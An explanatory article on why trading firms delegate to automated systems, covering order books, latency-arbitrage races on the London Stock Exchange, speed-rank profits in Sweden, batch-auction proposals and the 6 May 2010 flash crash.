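# Why trading firms hand large sums to automated systems: the gains from speed and the cost of failure

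## What a firm hands over when it automates trading

In algorithmic trading, software decides at least some of the timing, price, size or destination of orders. Its users range from pension funds, whose programs buy shares a little at a time, to companies that trade only their own money and respond to a price change within millionths of a second. The fast end of that range is called high-frequency trading. Firms that do it trade for their own account, depend on reacting within milliseconds or less, and hold most positions briefly.

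Automated trading is about forty years old. *Algorithmic Trading* (2023), a paper from the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, begins its short history in 1982, when American regulators allowed a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. Traders who wanted to profit from price gaps between the future and the shares had to trade many shares at once, and from the mid-1980s computers could enter those orders automatically. After the crash of 1987, the New York Stock Exchange barred such trades from its electronic order system for several weeks. People still argue about how much the programs contributed to the crash. Buying every share in the index took several minutes then, and it now takes a fraction of a second.

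### The order book

Most of this software acts on an order book, the list an exchange keeps of all the offers to buy or sell a share that nobody has yet accepted. A limit order names a price and waits in the book until someone trades against it or its owner cancels it. A market order names no price and trades at once against the best orders waiting. Suppose the book for one share looks like this:

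| Side | Price | Shares waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.03 | 500 |
| Sell | $10.02 | 300 |
| Buy | $10.00 | 400 |
| Buy | $9.99 | 600 |

The highest buying price, $10.00, is the bid, and the lowest selling price, $10.02, is the ask. The two-cent gap between them is the bid-ask spread. A market order to buy 500 shares takes the 300 on offer at $10.02 and another 200 at $10.03, so the buyer pays $5,012, or a little over $10.02 a share, and the spread widens to three cents. If the buyer instead sends a limit order for 500 shares at $10.02, it takes the same 300 shares, and the order for the other 200 waits in the book as the new bid. Either way, each trade happens at the price of the order already waiting, as *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability* (2010) shows with a similar book for Microsoft shares.

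Choosing between the two order types means weighing price against the certainty of trading. A limit order may get a better price, but *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) points out that it may never trade. The same paper notes that most exchanges fill the earliest order first when several wait at the same price, which is one reason to be quick.

A market maker is a firm that continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. In the book above, a market maker that buys at $10.00 and sells at $10.02 keeps two cents a share. It needs no opinion about the company, but it must move its orders when news arrives. If the news makes the share worth $10.10 while the market maker still has 300 shares on offer at $10.02, whoever buys them first gains $24 at its expense. Market makers therefore cancel and replace their orders constantly,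 and part of the profit from speed comes from being the first to cancel an outdated order or trade against one.

Most investors reach the market through a broker-dealer, a firm that trades for customers and for itself. A staff report from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, on market conditions in early 2021 describes the path of an order. The customer places it through an account, and the broker-dealer sends it to an exchange, to an alternative trading system (a venue that matches orders without being an exchange) or to a market maker that deals off the exchange. The choice of destination matters because the same share trades in many places at slightly different prices. A program called an order router makes that choice, and the failure that ruined Knight Capital in 2012 began in one. Routers often split the customer's whole order, the parent order, into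 smaller child orders, and must then track how much of the parent remains.

### Four degrees of delegation

At a minimum, a firm hands over the execution of its trading decisions. A fund manager decides to buy 200,000 shares by the end of the day, and an execution algorithm splits this parent order into smaller child orders and sets the time and price of each. The AFM gives the example of an algorithm that uses the volume-weighted average price, which is the average price of the day's trades weighted by trade size. People still choose the share, the amount and the deadline, and they can stop the order partway through. They make these choices once per parent order, perhaps a few times an hour, while the software sends child orders every few seconds or faster.

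A firm that uses a fixed-rule system also hands over the investment decision. In a 2019 survey reported by Markets Media, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British trading firms, described such systems as ones where the programmer "explicitly decides what decisions are being taken under which states of the world". The AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms* gives a simplified example in which some experienced traders agree that a share that has risen more than 1% in the past ten seconds will keep rising. A programmer turns this into a rule, and the program sends a buy order whenever a share meets it. People no longer pick the individual trades, but they still choose the strategy, the capital behind it, the thresholds and the largest position the program may hold before trading starts.

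The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade their own money control their algorithms. At many of them, a new algorithm needed approval from a wide range of departments. Firms tested algorithms against simulated or historical market stress, and some then sent small pilot trades into the live market and studied them closely. The FCA called the releases slow and phased, so the important human decisions are probably days or weeks apart. Many firms also kept a detailed inventory of who owned each algorithm and who could operate it, though in some cases the operators' names were missing. Once the program is running, people watch it and can press a kill switch, which cancels its open orders and stops it from sending new ones. Doing so takes seconds at best, after someone has noticed a problem.

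With a learned model, people no longer write the decision rule. The AFM illustrates this by replacing the 1% condition in its toy program with a logistic regression, a formula that weighs many inputs to estimate how likely the price is to rise. The regression has 1,000 inputs, and its weights are fitted to past data. The instruction to buy when a rise looks likely does not change. People still choose the data, the inputs, the aim of the training and the trading limits. But fitting sets the weights, and firms refit them regularly, so the program's behaviour can change without anyone editing its instructions.

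When the AFM questioned a sample of high-frequency firms in 2022, between 80% and 100% of their algorithms for shares and futures had a learned component, usually a price forecast based mainly on the state of the order book. Programmers had hard-coded the short list of actions the program could take in response: buy, sell, change an order or cancel it. None of the firms used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions pay best. The AFM warns that its sample does not represent high-frequency trading in general, and the field may have changed a lot in the four years since. Still, many of these systems combined a learned forecast with hand-written code, so the line between fixed rules and learned models is not sharp.

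The firms told the AFM that they were not very concerned about being unable to explain a forecast. They argued for judging an algorithm by its orders, however it arrived at them. This is reasonable as long as somebody can examine the orders in time. A fund that holds its positions for weeks can have a person read the model's list of trades before placing any of them, but a high-frequency firm can examine most of its orders only afterwards.

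A language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools that let it place trades itself. A person writes instructions in ordinary language, puts money in an account and chooses the tools. The model's output then determines what to trade, how much and when to get out, without a list of conditions that anyone could inspect beforehand. A language model generally needs seconds or minutes for a decision, which is slow by market standards but leaves time for a person to approve every order if the firm wants that. Most firms seem to want some control of this kind. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) reports that fully autonomous trading by AI agents "is not widespread" and typically remains subject to approvals that people have designed. The regulator adds that a firm stays fully accountable for its systems however complex they are. In experiments in 2025 and 2026, such agents nevertheless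 traded with real money.

### Why nobody approves each order

A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, even without having to read or think. *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (NBER, 2021) summarises a study in which Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill collected the messages sent between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. There were 2.2 billion messages for FTSE 350 shares alone, or about 51 million a day and 1,700 a second over a session of eight and a half hours. Checking them by hand, at one message per person per second, would have taken about 1,700 people working without a pause.

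The approvals would also have come too late. When several firms raced to trade at, or cancel, the same outdated price, the average race lasted 79 microseconds. A person takes more than 3,000 times as long to react. A market maker that required human approval for each cancellation would keep selling at outdated prices until the approval came.

People can approve limits in advance, which pre-trade controls then enforce. A pre-trade control is an automatic check that can block an order before it reaches the market, for instance because the order is too large or its price is far from the last trade. All ten firms in the FCA's review had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran them on an internal server, so that an order in breach could not leave the firm's gateway. These controls are also software, and their value depends on someone setting sensible thresholds and keeping them up to date. The FCA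 found that some firms had not properly defined or documented who was responsible for the controls.

India decides which investors need closer supervision by how fast they send orders. Those who send more than ten orders a second through a direct connection to their broker must register their algorithms with the exchange, according to Business Standard. That is far faster than anyone could place orders by clicking a mouse.

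### How much of the market is automated

India also publishes unusually regular figures on automation. Its National Stock Exchange (NSE) is the world's largest derivatives exchange by number of contracts and the third largest share exchange by number of trades. *Market Pulse*, the exchange's own monthly review, reports that algorithms accounted for 57% of the value of share trading there from April to June 2026, up from 39% in the financial year 2014–15 (Patnaik, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026). In equity derivatives, the share fell from 70% in 2024–25 to 66% in the same quarter of 2026.

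These percentages depend on how orders are labelled. NSE defines automated trading as the use of software that generates orders without manual entry once specified parameters are met, and it prescribes codes that identify algorithmic orders. BSE, India's other large exchange, states in its *Mode of Trading Data* (2024) that its breakdown is based on the terminal identification that brokers give when they enter an order. A broker that mislabels its orders therefore distorts the figure.

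The automated share also depends on the unit of measurement. Patnaik and colleagues measure it by turnover, using notional value for derivatives, which is the value of the assets underlying the contracts. When they count options by the premiums buyers pay, the algorithmic share of options trading is 60%. The AFM counted transactions instead and found a share of 74% across all Dutch trading venues in November 2020. Neither method includes orders cancelled before they trade, and since fast market makers cancel so many, the automated share of all messages is probably higher than any of these numbers. The figures also combine different degrees of delegation, since a pension fund's execution algorithm and a market maker's learned forecast both count as algorithmic.

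### Malfunction loss and market loss

Firms lose money with automated systems in two ways, and the difference matters for judging whether it was a mistake to delegate the trading. A market loss occurs when the price moves against an intended trade. For example, the market maker buys a share at $10.00, within its limits and as its owners planned, and the price drops to $9.90. A malfunction loss occurs when a fault in software, data or procedure causes trades that nobody intended.

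A faulty program might repeatedly buy 100 shares at the ask and sell them at the bid. In the book above, each round would cost the firm $2, or two cents a share, which is what a working market maker earns. At 1,000 rounds a second, the firm would lose $7.2 million in an hour without any move in the share price, if other traders kept refilling the book at the same prices. A position limit reduces losses from price moves by keeping the position small, but losses from a malfunction can grow with the number of orders, and the fault may be in the code that is supposed to count them.

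In practice, a malfunction and market movements can both contribute to the same loss. A firm that discovers a position it never wanted has to sell it, at a price that depends on how the market has moved in the meantime. The whole loss still counts as a malfunction loss, because nobody chose to hold the position. The fault would be just as serious if the firm happened to make a profit.

Intention is also harder to establish when no person chose the trade. The AFM describes a high-frequency market maker whose program reacted to its own orders. When it placed a new order, it detected the change in the book and cancelled its orders, which led it to place another. The resulting burst of entries and cancellations disturbed the market. Every step may have followed the written rule, yet the AFM lists the case among algorithms that did not behave as their developers intended. It therefore makes sense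 to judge a trade by what people had approved the system to do, and the better inventories in the FCA's review described each algorithm's intended behaviour. That description is necessarily less precise for a learned model. A bad trade may come from corrupted data or from a reasonable forecast that turned out wrong, and the order looks the same in both cases.

Most of the systems that have lost money through malfunction were not AI in the modern sense. Knight's router and the software that executed a Citigroup trader's mistyped order in 2022 followed instructions that people had written, rather than rules learned from data. They were able to cause losses because they could send orders quickly and had access to their firms' money.

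## The speed race on the London Stock Exchange and what automation earns

Firms give software this speed and access because some profits go only to whoever reacts first. The clearest example is latency arbitrage, which *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill, 2021) describes as a trading opportunity so mechanical that winning it depends mainly on speed. The paper measures how often firms on the London Stock Exchange competed for such opportunities in autumn 2015 and how much the winners gained.

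A simple fixed-rule system can compete in these races, and some firms build their algorithms directly into hardware. The London data show which firms sent the orders but not what methods they used, so some firms may also have used learned models.

### How a stale quote becomes a prize

Traders call an order waiting in the book a quote, and an outdated one a stale quote. The future on the S&P 500 index trades in Chicago, and a fund that holds the shares in the index trades near New York. When the price of the future jumps up, the fund is worth more too, but the news takes a few milliseconds to reach New York. Until it arrives, the market maker in the fund keeps offering it at the old price, which is now a stale quote.

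Firms with fast connections then learn of the jump at nearly the same moment. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, while other firms send orders to buy at the old price, which traders call sniping. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, in the order they arrive, so the market maker avoids the loss only if its cancellation arrives first.

In *Experiments in high frequency trading*, Aldrich and Lopez Vargas give an example of two market makers who both believe a share is worth 100, and who both bid 99 and offer at 101. One has paid for speed, so its messages reach the exchange in 100 milliseconds, while the other's take 500. The value then jumps to 105, and the fast firm moves its quotes to 104 and 106. Its new bid of 104 arrives while the slow firm's offer at 101 is still in the book, so the two orders trade at 101. The fast firm gains 4 and the slow firm loses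 4. The fast firm made this gain just by updating its own quotes, without searching for a stale one.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, found that prices which move together over time spans people notice don't do so over milliseconds. They put the value of sniping between the S&P 500 future and the fund that tracks the same index at about $75 million a year, for that pair alone. They blame the design of exchanges, which accept orders at any instant and process them one by one. Even if every firm received the news simultaneously and used identical equipment, the exchange would still process one firm's message first, and that firm would take the profit. Market makers can therefore lose money to traders who know no more than they do, whereas in older theories of trading they lose it to traders who are better informed.

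### Why more competitors do not shrink the prize

Competition would normally remove most of a profit this easy to understand. Budish and colleagues built a model in which the profit persists, and a simplified version needs only a few numbers.

Several equally fast firms trade a share worth $10.00. One acts as the market maker and keeps quotes in the book to buy 100 shares at $10.00 − *h* and sell 100 at $10.00 + *h*, so the spread is 2*h*. The others wait for a chance to snipe. Each minute, *a* investors arrive who want to trade for reasons of their own, and each pays the market maker *h* per share. Each minute also brings *b* pieces of public news, each of which moves the share's value up or down by *J*, which is larger than *h*. Whoever snipes the stale quote gains *J* − *h* per share.

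If there are *N* firms and each is equally likely to win a race, the market maker fails to cancel in time in (*N* − 1)/*N* of the races. Each sniper wins 1/*N* of them. Their earnings per share quoted are therefore:

- Market maker: *a* × *h* − *b* × (*J* − *h*) × (*N* − 1)/*N*
- Each sniper: *b* × (*J* − *h*)/*N*

Firms can switch between the roles, so both must pay equally well. If market making paid more, a sniper would offer investors a narrower spread and take over the business. If sniping paid more, nobody would want to post quotes at that spread. Setting the two expressions equal gives the condition for the spread:

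*a* × *h* = *b* × (*J* − *h*)

Suppose ten investors and two pieces of news arrive each minute, and each piece of news moves the value by six cents. Then *h* is one cent and the spread is two cents. Investors pay $10 a minute, because each trades 100 shares at a cost of one cent a share. The snipers' prize is also $10 a minute, because each of the two stale quotes is worth five cents a share on 100 shares. With five firms, the market maker loses $8 of its $10 in races and keeps $2, and each of the four snipers also earns $2. With ten firms, each earns $1.

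The condition depends on neither the number of firms nor their speed. Investors therefore pay the same spread in both cases, and new competitors only divide the money into smaller shares. If everyone's equipment became ten times faster, the spread would still be two cents. In the full model, the news varies in size, and firms keep entering until each firm's share of the prize just covers the cost of being fast.

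The same numbers show why firms buy equipment that doesn't benefit them as a group. Suppose only two firms compete, and faster equipment costs $3 a minute. If both are equally fast, they split the $10, but if only one buys the faster equipment, it wins every race and takes the full $10.

| | Firm B stays slow | Firm B buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A stays slow | A earns $5, B earns $5 | A earns $0, B earns $7 |
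| Firm A buys speed | A earns $7, B earns $0 | A earns $2, B earns $2 |

Firm A earns $2 a minute more by buying speed, whatever firm B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore buy it and earn $2 a minute each, although they would have earned $5 each if neither had. In this example, buying speed is the better choice whenever it costs less than half the prize. Budish and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma and argue that investors pay for it through the spread.

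The table also shows the choice facing a firm that is nervous about handing its orders to fast software. Once its rival is fast, the firm cannot avoid the risk of a malfunction and still keep its old profit of $5. If it stays slow, it earns nothing from this kind of trading.

### Finding the races in London

Researchers had struggled to measure latency arbitrage because ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel. The data record only changes to the order book, and a sniper who arrives too late doesn't change it. But the exchange sends that sniper a message that the order failed, and it sends a similar message to a market maker who tries to cancel too late. The FCA used its legal powers to obtain all such messages for FTSE 350 shares from 17 August to 16 October 2015. Aquilina and colleagues left out one day with corrupted data.

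A device just outside the exchange's firewall stamped every message with the time, to a ten-millionth of a second. The sender could do nothing to speed up the message after that point, so the time stamp is a good measure of who won a race.

Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price, on the same side of the book and at practically the same time. At least one had to be trying to trade, at least one had to succeed and at least one had to fail. The researchers defined "practically the same time" to mean that the second message arrived before its sender could have reacted to the outcome of the first. They calculated this window by adding the exchange's own processing time, typically about 150 microseconds, to the fastest reaction they saw from any firm, which was 29 microseconds. They capped the window at 500 microseconds.

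By this definition, the average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Very few of these were coincidences. If the relevant messages had arrived at random, two would have landed within 500 microseconds of each other on the same side of the book only three or four times a day. The average share in the FTSE 250, which covers smaller companies, had about 70 races a day.

The most common gap between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds. The median was 46 microseconds, and a minority of slower races pulled the average higher. Some finishes were so close that chance differences inside the exchange's computers decided them, and in about 4% of races a message that arrived later won. For the average FTSE 100 share, a day's races lasted 0.043 seconds in total but accounted for 22% of the day's trading volume.

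Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both the wins and the losses. Their frequent losses suggest that they were close in speed and that no single firm could count on winning. In the original model, a fast market maker tries to cancel its quote while its fast rivals try to snipe it. But in London, a handful of very fast firms mostly took money from slower ones. Snipers won about 90% of the races, and firms outside the top six had posted 58% of the quotes that snipers took. Four of the top six took about five times as much as they offered. Aquilina and colleagues had to extend the model to allow for slow market makers, who lose every race and set their spreads to cover the losses.

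### Two pounds at a time

To value a race, the researchers compared the price that the winner paid or received with the midpoint between bid and ask ten seconds later. The average FTSE 100 race was worth about half a tick (the smallest possible price move) per share, or just under £2 in total. In 29% of all races, the winner was showing a loss after ten seconds, so the signals that set off the races were sometimes misleading.

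The most successful firm won 21% of about 54,000 FTSE 100 races a day, or more than 11,000. If its wins were of average value, about £2 each, they were worth around £21,000 a day, or a little over £5 million a year. This is not much for a company that has to pay for the fastest connections available, but it covers only one exchange. Software can collect these small gains thousands of times a day, which no person could do, and it can compete in many markets at once.

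Profits from all the races came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of one percent) of total trading volume, or 0.53 basis points excluding the volume in the races themselves. Aquilina and colleagues call this a tax on trading, because market makers have to recover their losses from other customers through the spread. Someone trading £10,000 of shares paid about £3 more than the midpoint price, and roughly 50 pence of that £3 covered the races. The researchers conclude that eliminating latency arbitrage would make trading 17% cheaper by this measure.

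These results depend heavily on how close together in time two messages must be to count as a race. A narrow window misses races between firms whose speeds differ somewhat, and a wide one may include unrelated orders. The worldwide estimates in the last column are for 2018.

| Time window for a race | Races a day per FTSE 100 share | Share of all trading volume | Saving if races ended | Worldwide prize |
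|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 297 | 10% | 7% | $2.3 billion |
| Main definition | 537 | 21% | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| 3 milliseconds | 800 | 44% | 42% | $8.4 billion |

On the London Stock Exchange, race profits rose and fell almost in proportion to trading volume, which explained about 81% of their day-to-day variation. The researchers therefore estimated worldwide profits by applying the London rate to trading volumes on other exchanges. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy and volatile, an estimate that also accounted for volatility put worldwide race profits at about $7 billion, with a range from $3.1 billion to $11.4 billion.

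This assumes that other stock markets resemble London's, which may not be true. American shares trade on many more venues, which gives quotes more chances to go stale. The estimates also leave out futures, bonds, currencies and electronic trading away from exchanges. On the other hand, some exchanges' reported volumes include opening and closing auctions, where nobody can win a race by being a microsecond early.

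Another limitation is that the data are old. Even the estimate for 2020 uses races from 2015, and the technology has advanced in the eleven years since. By 2021, firms were already competing over nanoseconds (billionths of a second), so the typical winning margin has probably shrunk. It is harder to guess whether the total prize has changed. In the model, the prize depends on how often investors trade and how much prices move, not on how fast the equipment is.

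### Being faster than the others

Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, tested whether firms profit from speed itself or only from being faster than their rivals. They obtained records from Sweden's financial regulator of trades in 25 large companies from 2010 to 2014, covering every trading venue and including the traders' names. They identified 16 high-frequency firms. To estimate a firm's reaction time, they looked for cases in which someone traded against one of its waiting orders and the firm then traded against someone else's order in the same share, and they measured the shortest gaps between the two trades. For the fastest firm, the gap fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014.

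Firms outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 kronor a day from these shares, after allowing for differences in how they traded. Being among the five fastest added about 15,500 kronor, and being the very fastest added another 24,600. The fastest firm thus earned about 51,000 kronor a day ($6,500 at the exchange rate of late 2014), nearly five times as much as firms outside the top five. Once the researchers accounted for a firm's speed rank, its reaction time in microseconds no longer had a statistically significant effect.

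The fastest firms earned more than the others because they traded more. Their profit per krona traded was not clearly higher, which suggests that speed helped them reach opportunities first without making them better judges of what a share was worth. This fits the race model well, although a firm with excellent engineers might be fast and also profit for reasons other than speed.

To get closer to cause and effect, Baron and colleagues studied two upgrades, in March 2011 and September 2012, in which the Stockholm exchange sold faster connections to firms that kept their computers in its data centre. Three firms moved up the speed ranking around these dates and four moved down. Revenue rose in both groups, but more among the firms that had moved up. Seven firms are too few to settle whether speed caused the difference, and the researchers call the result suggestive. In the version published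 in 2019, they again conclude that differences in relative speed account for large differences in performance.

The advantage also lasted, as revenue was no less concentrated at the end of the five years than at the start, even though new firms had entered. The newcomers tended to be slower, earn less and leave. An earlier version of the study, by Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2014), found a similar concentration among traders of S&P 500 futures and described the industry as winner-takes-all. A firm deciding how carefully to test a faster program therefore has reason to worry about delay, since it can lose much of its revenue by being even slightly slower than its rivals.

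### One losing day in 1,238

Virtu, an American high-frequency trading firm, stated in its prospectus for a 2014 public share sale that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days, according to Baron and colleagues. Yet its chief executive, Doug Cifu, indicated that same year that only about 51% or 52% of its trades were profitable, according to Aquilina and colleagues.

These two statements are compatible if the number of trades is large enough. Suppose that 51% of trades win, that wins and losses are the same size, and that the outcome of one trade does not affect the next. A person who made 100 trades a day would lose money on nearly four days in ten. An automated system that made 10,000 would lose on about one day in 45, and one that made 25,000 on about one day in 1,300. Real trades are less independent, because a sudden fall in the market can hurt many positions together, but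 the arithmetic shows how automation can turn a tiny advantage into a steady income.

The record is much less informative about malfunctions. It covers about five years, and a fault that occurs once every ten years on average has about a 60% chance of not occurring in that time. A firm could therefore make a profit almost every day and still face a serious danger from its own software.

Company accounts show what firms earn from all their trading, of which races are only a part. Baron and colleagues collected public filings from five firms, including Virtu, Flow Traders and Knight's successor, KCG, for various years between 2009 and 2015. Trading profits ranged from 27% to 65% of trading revenue. Communications, equipment, technology and other fixed costs made up only 15% to 30% of total costs, while fees and financing for individual trades generally made up a larger share.

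The same caution applies to the revenues of today's largest trading firms, such as Jane Street, Citadel Securities and Hudson River Trading. Press reports of these revenues often rely on unaudited figures or unnamed sources. The totals can also include gains on investments and on positions held for days or longer, so a record year does not necessarily mean that speed has become more profitable.

### Cheaper trading or wasted money

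In *Flash Boys* (2014), Michael Lewis called the market rigged. Two years later Bill Harts, who headed a lobby group for high-frequency firms, dismissed widespread latency arbitrage as a myth. Aquilina and colleagues see some truth in both positions. The cost per trade is too small to matter to a household saving for retirement, but a 17% reduction in trading costs would be valuable to a large investor. A few firms also make a lot of money from the current system.

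The strongest argument for automation is that trading became much cheaper as computers replaced people on trading floors. Critics of the speed race accept this, but reply that most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms began competing over microseconds, and that investors could keep the savings if the race ended.

Defenders also argue that fast traders make prices more accurate. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) summarises a 2014 study in which Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan found that high-frequency traders tended to trade in the direction of lasting price changes and against temporary errors. Fast traders may also be more willing to buy shares from someone who wants to sell now, and to hold them until another buyer turns up. These benefits are real, but they do not justify every increase in speed. A pension fund may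 gain if a price adjusts in a second instead of a minute, but it is hard to see what it gains if the price adjusts ten microseconds sooner.

A defender of fast trading could answer that useful and wasteful speed are hard to separate, because a fast connection also lets a market maker withdraw stale quotes and so offer a narrower spread. The Swedish evidence partly supports this, because the fastest firms did better both when they posted quotes and when they traded against other people's. In London, however, only two of the six leading firms combined sniping with substantial market making. The other four won more than half of all races but supplied only 11% of the quotes that traders took in them.

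The $5 billion estimate measures money that changes hands, not waste. When a sniper gains £2 at a market maker's expense, society is no poorer. The waste is what firms spend to win, including microwave links, cables under the ocean, space beside the exchange's computers and the time of very skilled people. In the model, firms compete until they have spent the entire prize this way. The profit margins in the filings suggest that real firms keep a good part of it, perhaps because newcomers find it so hard to catch up. That would make the race less wasteful than the model implies, but investors would still pay just as much for it.

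### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues want exchanges to replace continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short interval, then execute them together at the single price where supply meets demand. Their 2013 draft suggested an interval of one second, which became a tenth of a second in the version that Budish, Cramton and Shim published in 2015.

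In the earlier example, the market maker was offering 100 shares at $10.01 when news raised their value to $10.06. In a batch auction, it would have the rest of the interval to cancel. If it didn't, the snipers would have to outbid one another, because arriving first would not be enough to win. Several competing snipers would push the auction price up to about $10.06, so the market maker would sell at the new value. Speed would help only with news that broke just before the auction. If auctions ran every tenth of a second and a sniper could react 100 microseconds sooner than the market maker, that advantage would matter for only about 0.1% of the news.

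*A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2020) discusses an alternative that exchanges could use, an asymmetric speed bump. It briefly delays orders that might snipe a stale quote but does not delay cancellations, so the market maker gets a small head start. Trading stays continuous, and exchanges would have less to change.

In a letter to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, Budish, Cramton and Shim argued that batching would also make markets more stable. More shares would be on offer near the current price, so a sudden large order would move the price less, and computers would have time to finish processing one set of orders before starting the next. Batching would not necessarily protect a firm from its own faulty program, which could still send a thousand unwanted orders into a single auction.

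Budish helped design batch auctions and helped produce the London estimates, so measurements by researchers with no stake in batch auctions would be especially useful. Aquilina and colleagues invited others to repeat their work in different markets and promised to release their code.

In the published version of their paper, Budish, Lee and Shim report that the large established exchanges had not embraced batch auctions. They explain this with a model of competition between exchanges. In the model, the first exchange to introduce batch auctions would attract customers and could charge them for the better market. Its rivals would then copy the design, and competition would push trading fees back down. By then, no exchange could earn money from the speed race, so an exchange that looks ahead may prefer to let the race continue, whatever the benefits of batch auctions to investors.

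## The crash of 6 May 2010, when programs worked as designed

The speed race takes a small amount from each trade, but on 6 May 2010 automated trading did far more visible damage in about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the day together and did not trace the damage to a software fault.

Share prices had been falling since the morning on bad economic news from Europe. In preliminary figures, the SEC and CFTC (2010) put the S&P 500 index 1.8% below the previous day's close at 2:00 pm New York time, 4.4% below at 2:40 and 8.6% below a few minutes later. By 3:08 most shares were back at normal prices. The main account of the crash and recovery is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), which the staffs of the CFTC and SEC published that September. The program at the centre of the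 crash followed fixed rules, though some of the fast firms may have used learned models.

### Selling 9% of the last minute's volume

The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 that trades only on the electronic platform of CME Group, which runs the main Chicago futures exchanges. One contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that afternoon. At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls in the shares it owned. FOW noted in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* that the regulators did not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed.

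The company gave this parent order to an execution algorithm that targeted sales equal to 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". Tying sales to volume is a common way to avoid flooding a market. The program sells more slowly when few people are trading and faster when many are, on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of buyers.

That assumption fails when fast firms trade the same contracts among themselves. Suppose other traders exchange 20,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands ten times within the minute, counting the original sale, because fast firms keep reselling it.

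| Minute | Contracts the program sells | Total volume |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 1,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 3,420 | 54,200 |
| 3 | 4,878 | 68,780 |
| 4 | 6,190 | 81,900 |

By the fourth minute the program is selling more than three times as fast as in the first, although no new buyers who want to keep the contracts have arrived. The sales would eventually level off with ten trades per contract, but with twelve they would keep growing until the program had nothing left to sell. This is because each contract sold would add more than one to the next minute's sales.

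The real program sped up too. It sold about 35,000 contracts, or about 2,600 a minute, in the thirteen and a half minutes before the exchange paused trading. According to CME Group (2010), the whole sale took about twenty minutes, so the program sold the remaining 40,000 contracts at roughly 6,000 a minute.

People at the fund company had chosen this rule and knew of alternatives. The CFTC and SEC found that the company had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar amount, using manual trading and algorithms that also considered price and time. On 6 May, even a simple instruction to stop if the future fell 2% below its starting price would have interrupted the sale before the price reached its low. But the company had intended every sale, so anything it lost by selling at low prices was a market loss.

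### The fall and the five-second pause

At first the program sold contracts easily. Some buyers were investors who wanted to hold the contracts, and others were high-frequency firms, which together built up a net holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 these firms sold about 2,000 contracts, competing with the program for buyers, and the price of the future fell about 3%.

Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold individual shares or a fund that tracks the S&P 500. In a calm market, this trade keeps the prices of futures and shares in line. That afternoon, it spread the fall from the Chicago futures market to the stock market, and the fund also lost about 3%.

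Then the high-frequency firms began trading mostly with one another, in what the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, or 49% of all volume, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Despite this heavy volume, by 2:45:28 the book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, which the program could sell in half a minute. That was less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

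At that moment CME's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The pause was a safeguard against chains of stop orders, which become active once the price reaches a set level. When a falling price activates one stop order to sell, that sale can push the price down far enough to activate the next. The safeguard halts trading if such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Firms could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set the reopening price. In effect, the exchange held a single batch auction of the kind that Budish and colleagues recommend.

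The pause worked. According to CME Group, the market reopened at about 1,056.50 and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes, to 1,097. Five seconds gave people almost no time to think, but it was probably long enough for other programs to detect the low price and send buy orders. The fund company's program kept selling throughout the rebound.

### Prices of one cent

Many individual shares kept collapsing after the futures contract had begun to recover. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) gives lows of $39.37 for Procter & Gamble and $67.98 for 3M. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, had been worth about $40 that day but traded at one cent.

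Accenture shares sold for a cent because the only buy orders left were stub quotes, which market makers had placed at extreme prices without expecting them to trade. Exchanges required market makers to keep both a buy and a sell order in the book, but allowed them to set such prices. Once the ordinary buy orders had gone, a market order to sell went through at whatever price remained. Many of these sales came from small investors whose stop orders had been triggered as prices fell. Likewise, some buyers paid as much as $100,000 a share.

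The ordinary buy orders had disappeared partly because of the market makers' own safeguards. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause if prices moved too far too quickly. The CFTC and SEC explain that these pauses gave traders and risk managers time to work out what was happening before they resumed trading. Staff had good reason to be cautious, because the price data might be wrong, the firm might already be close to its position limits, and its computers might not cope with the volume. Some feared there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

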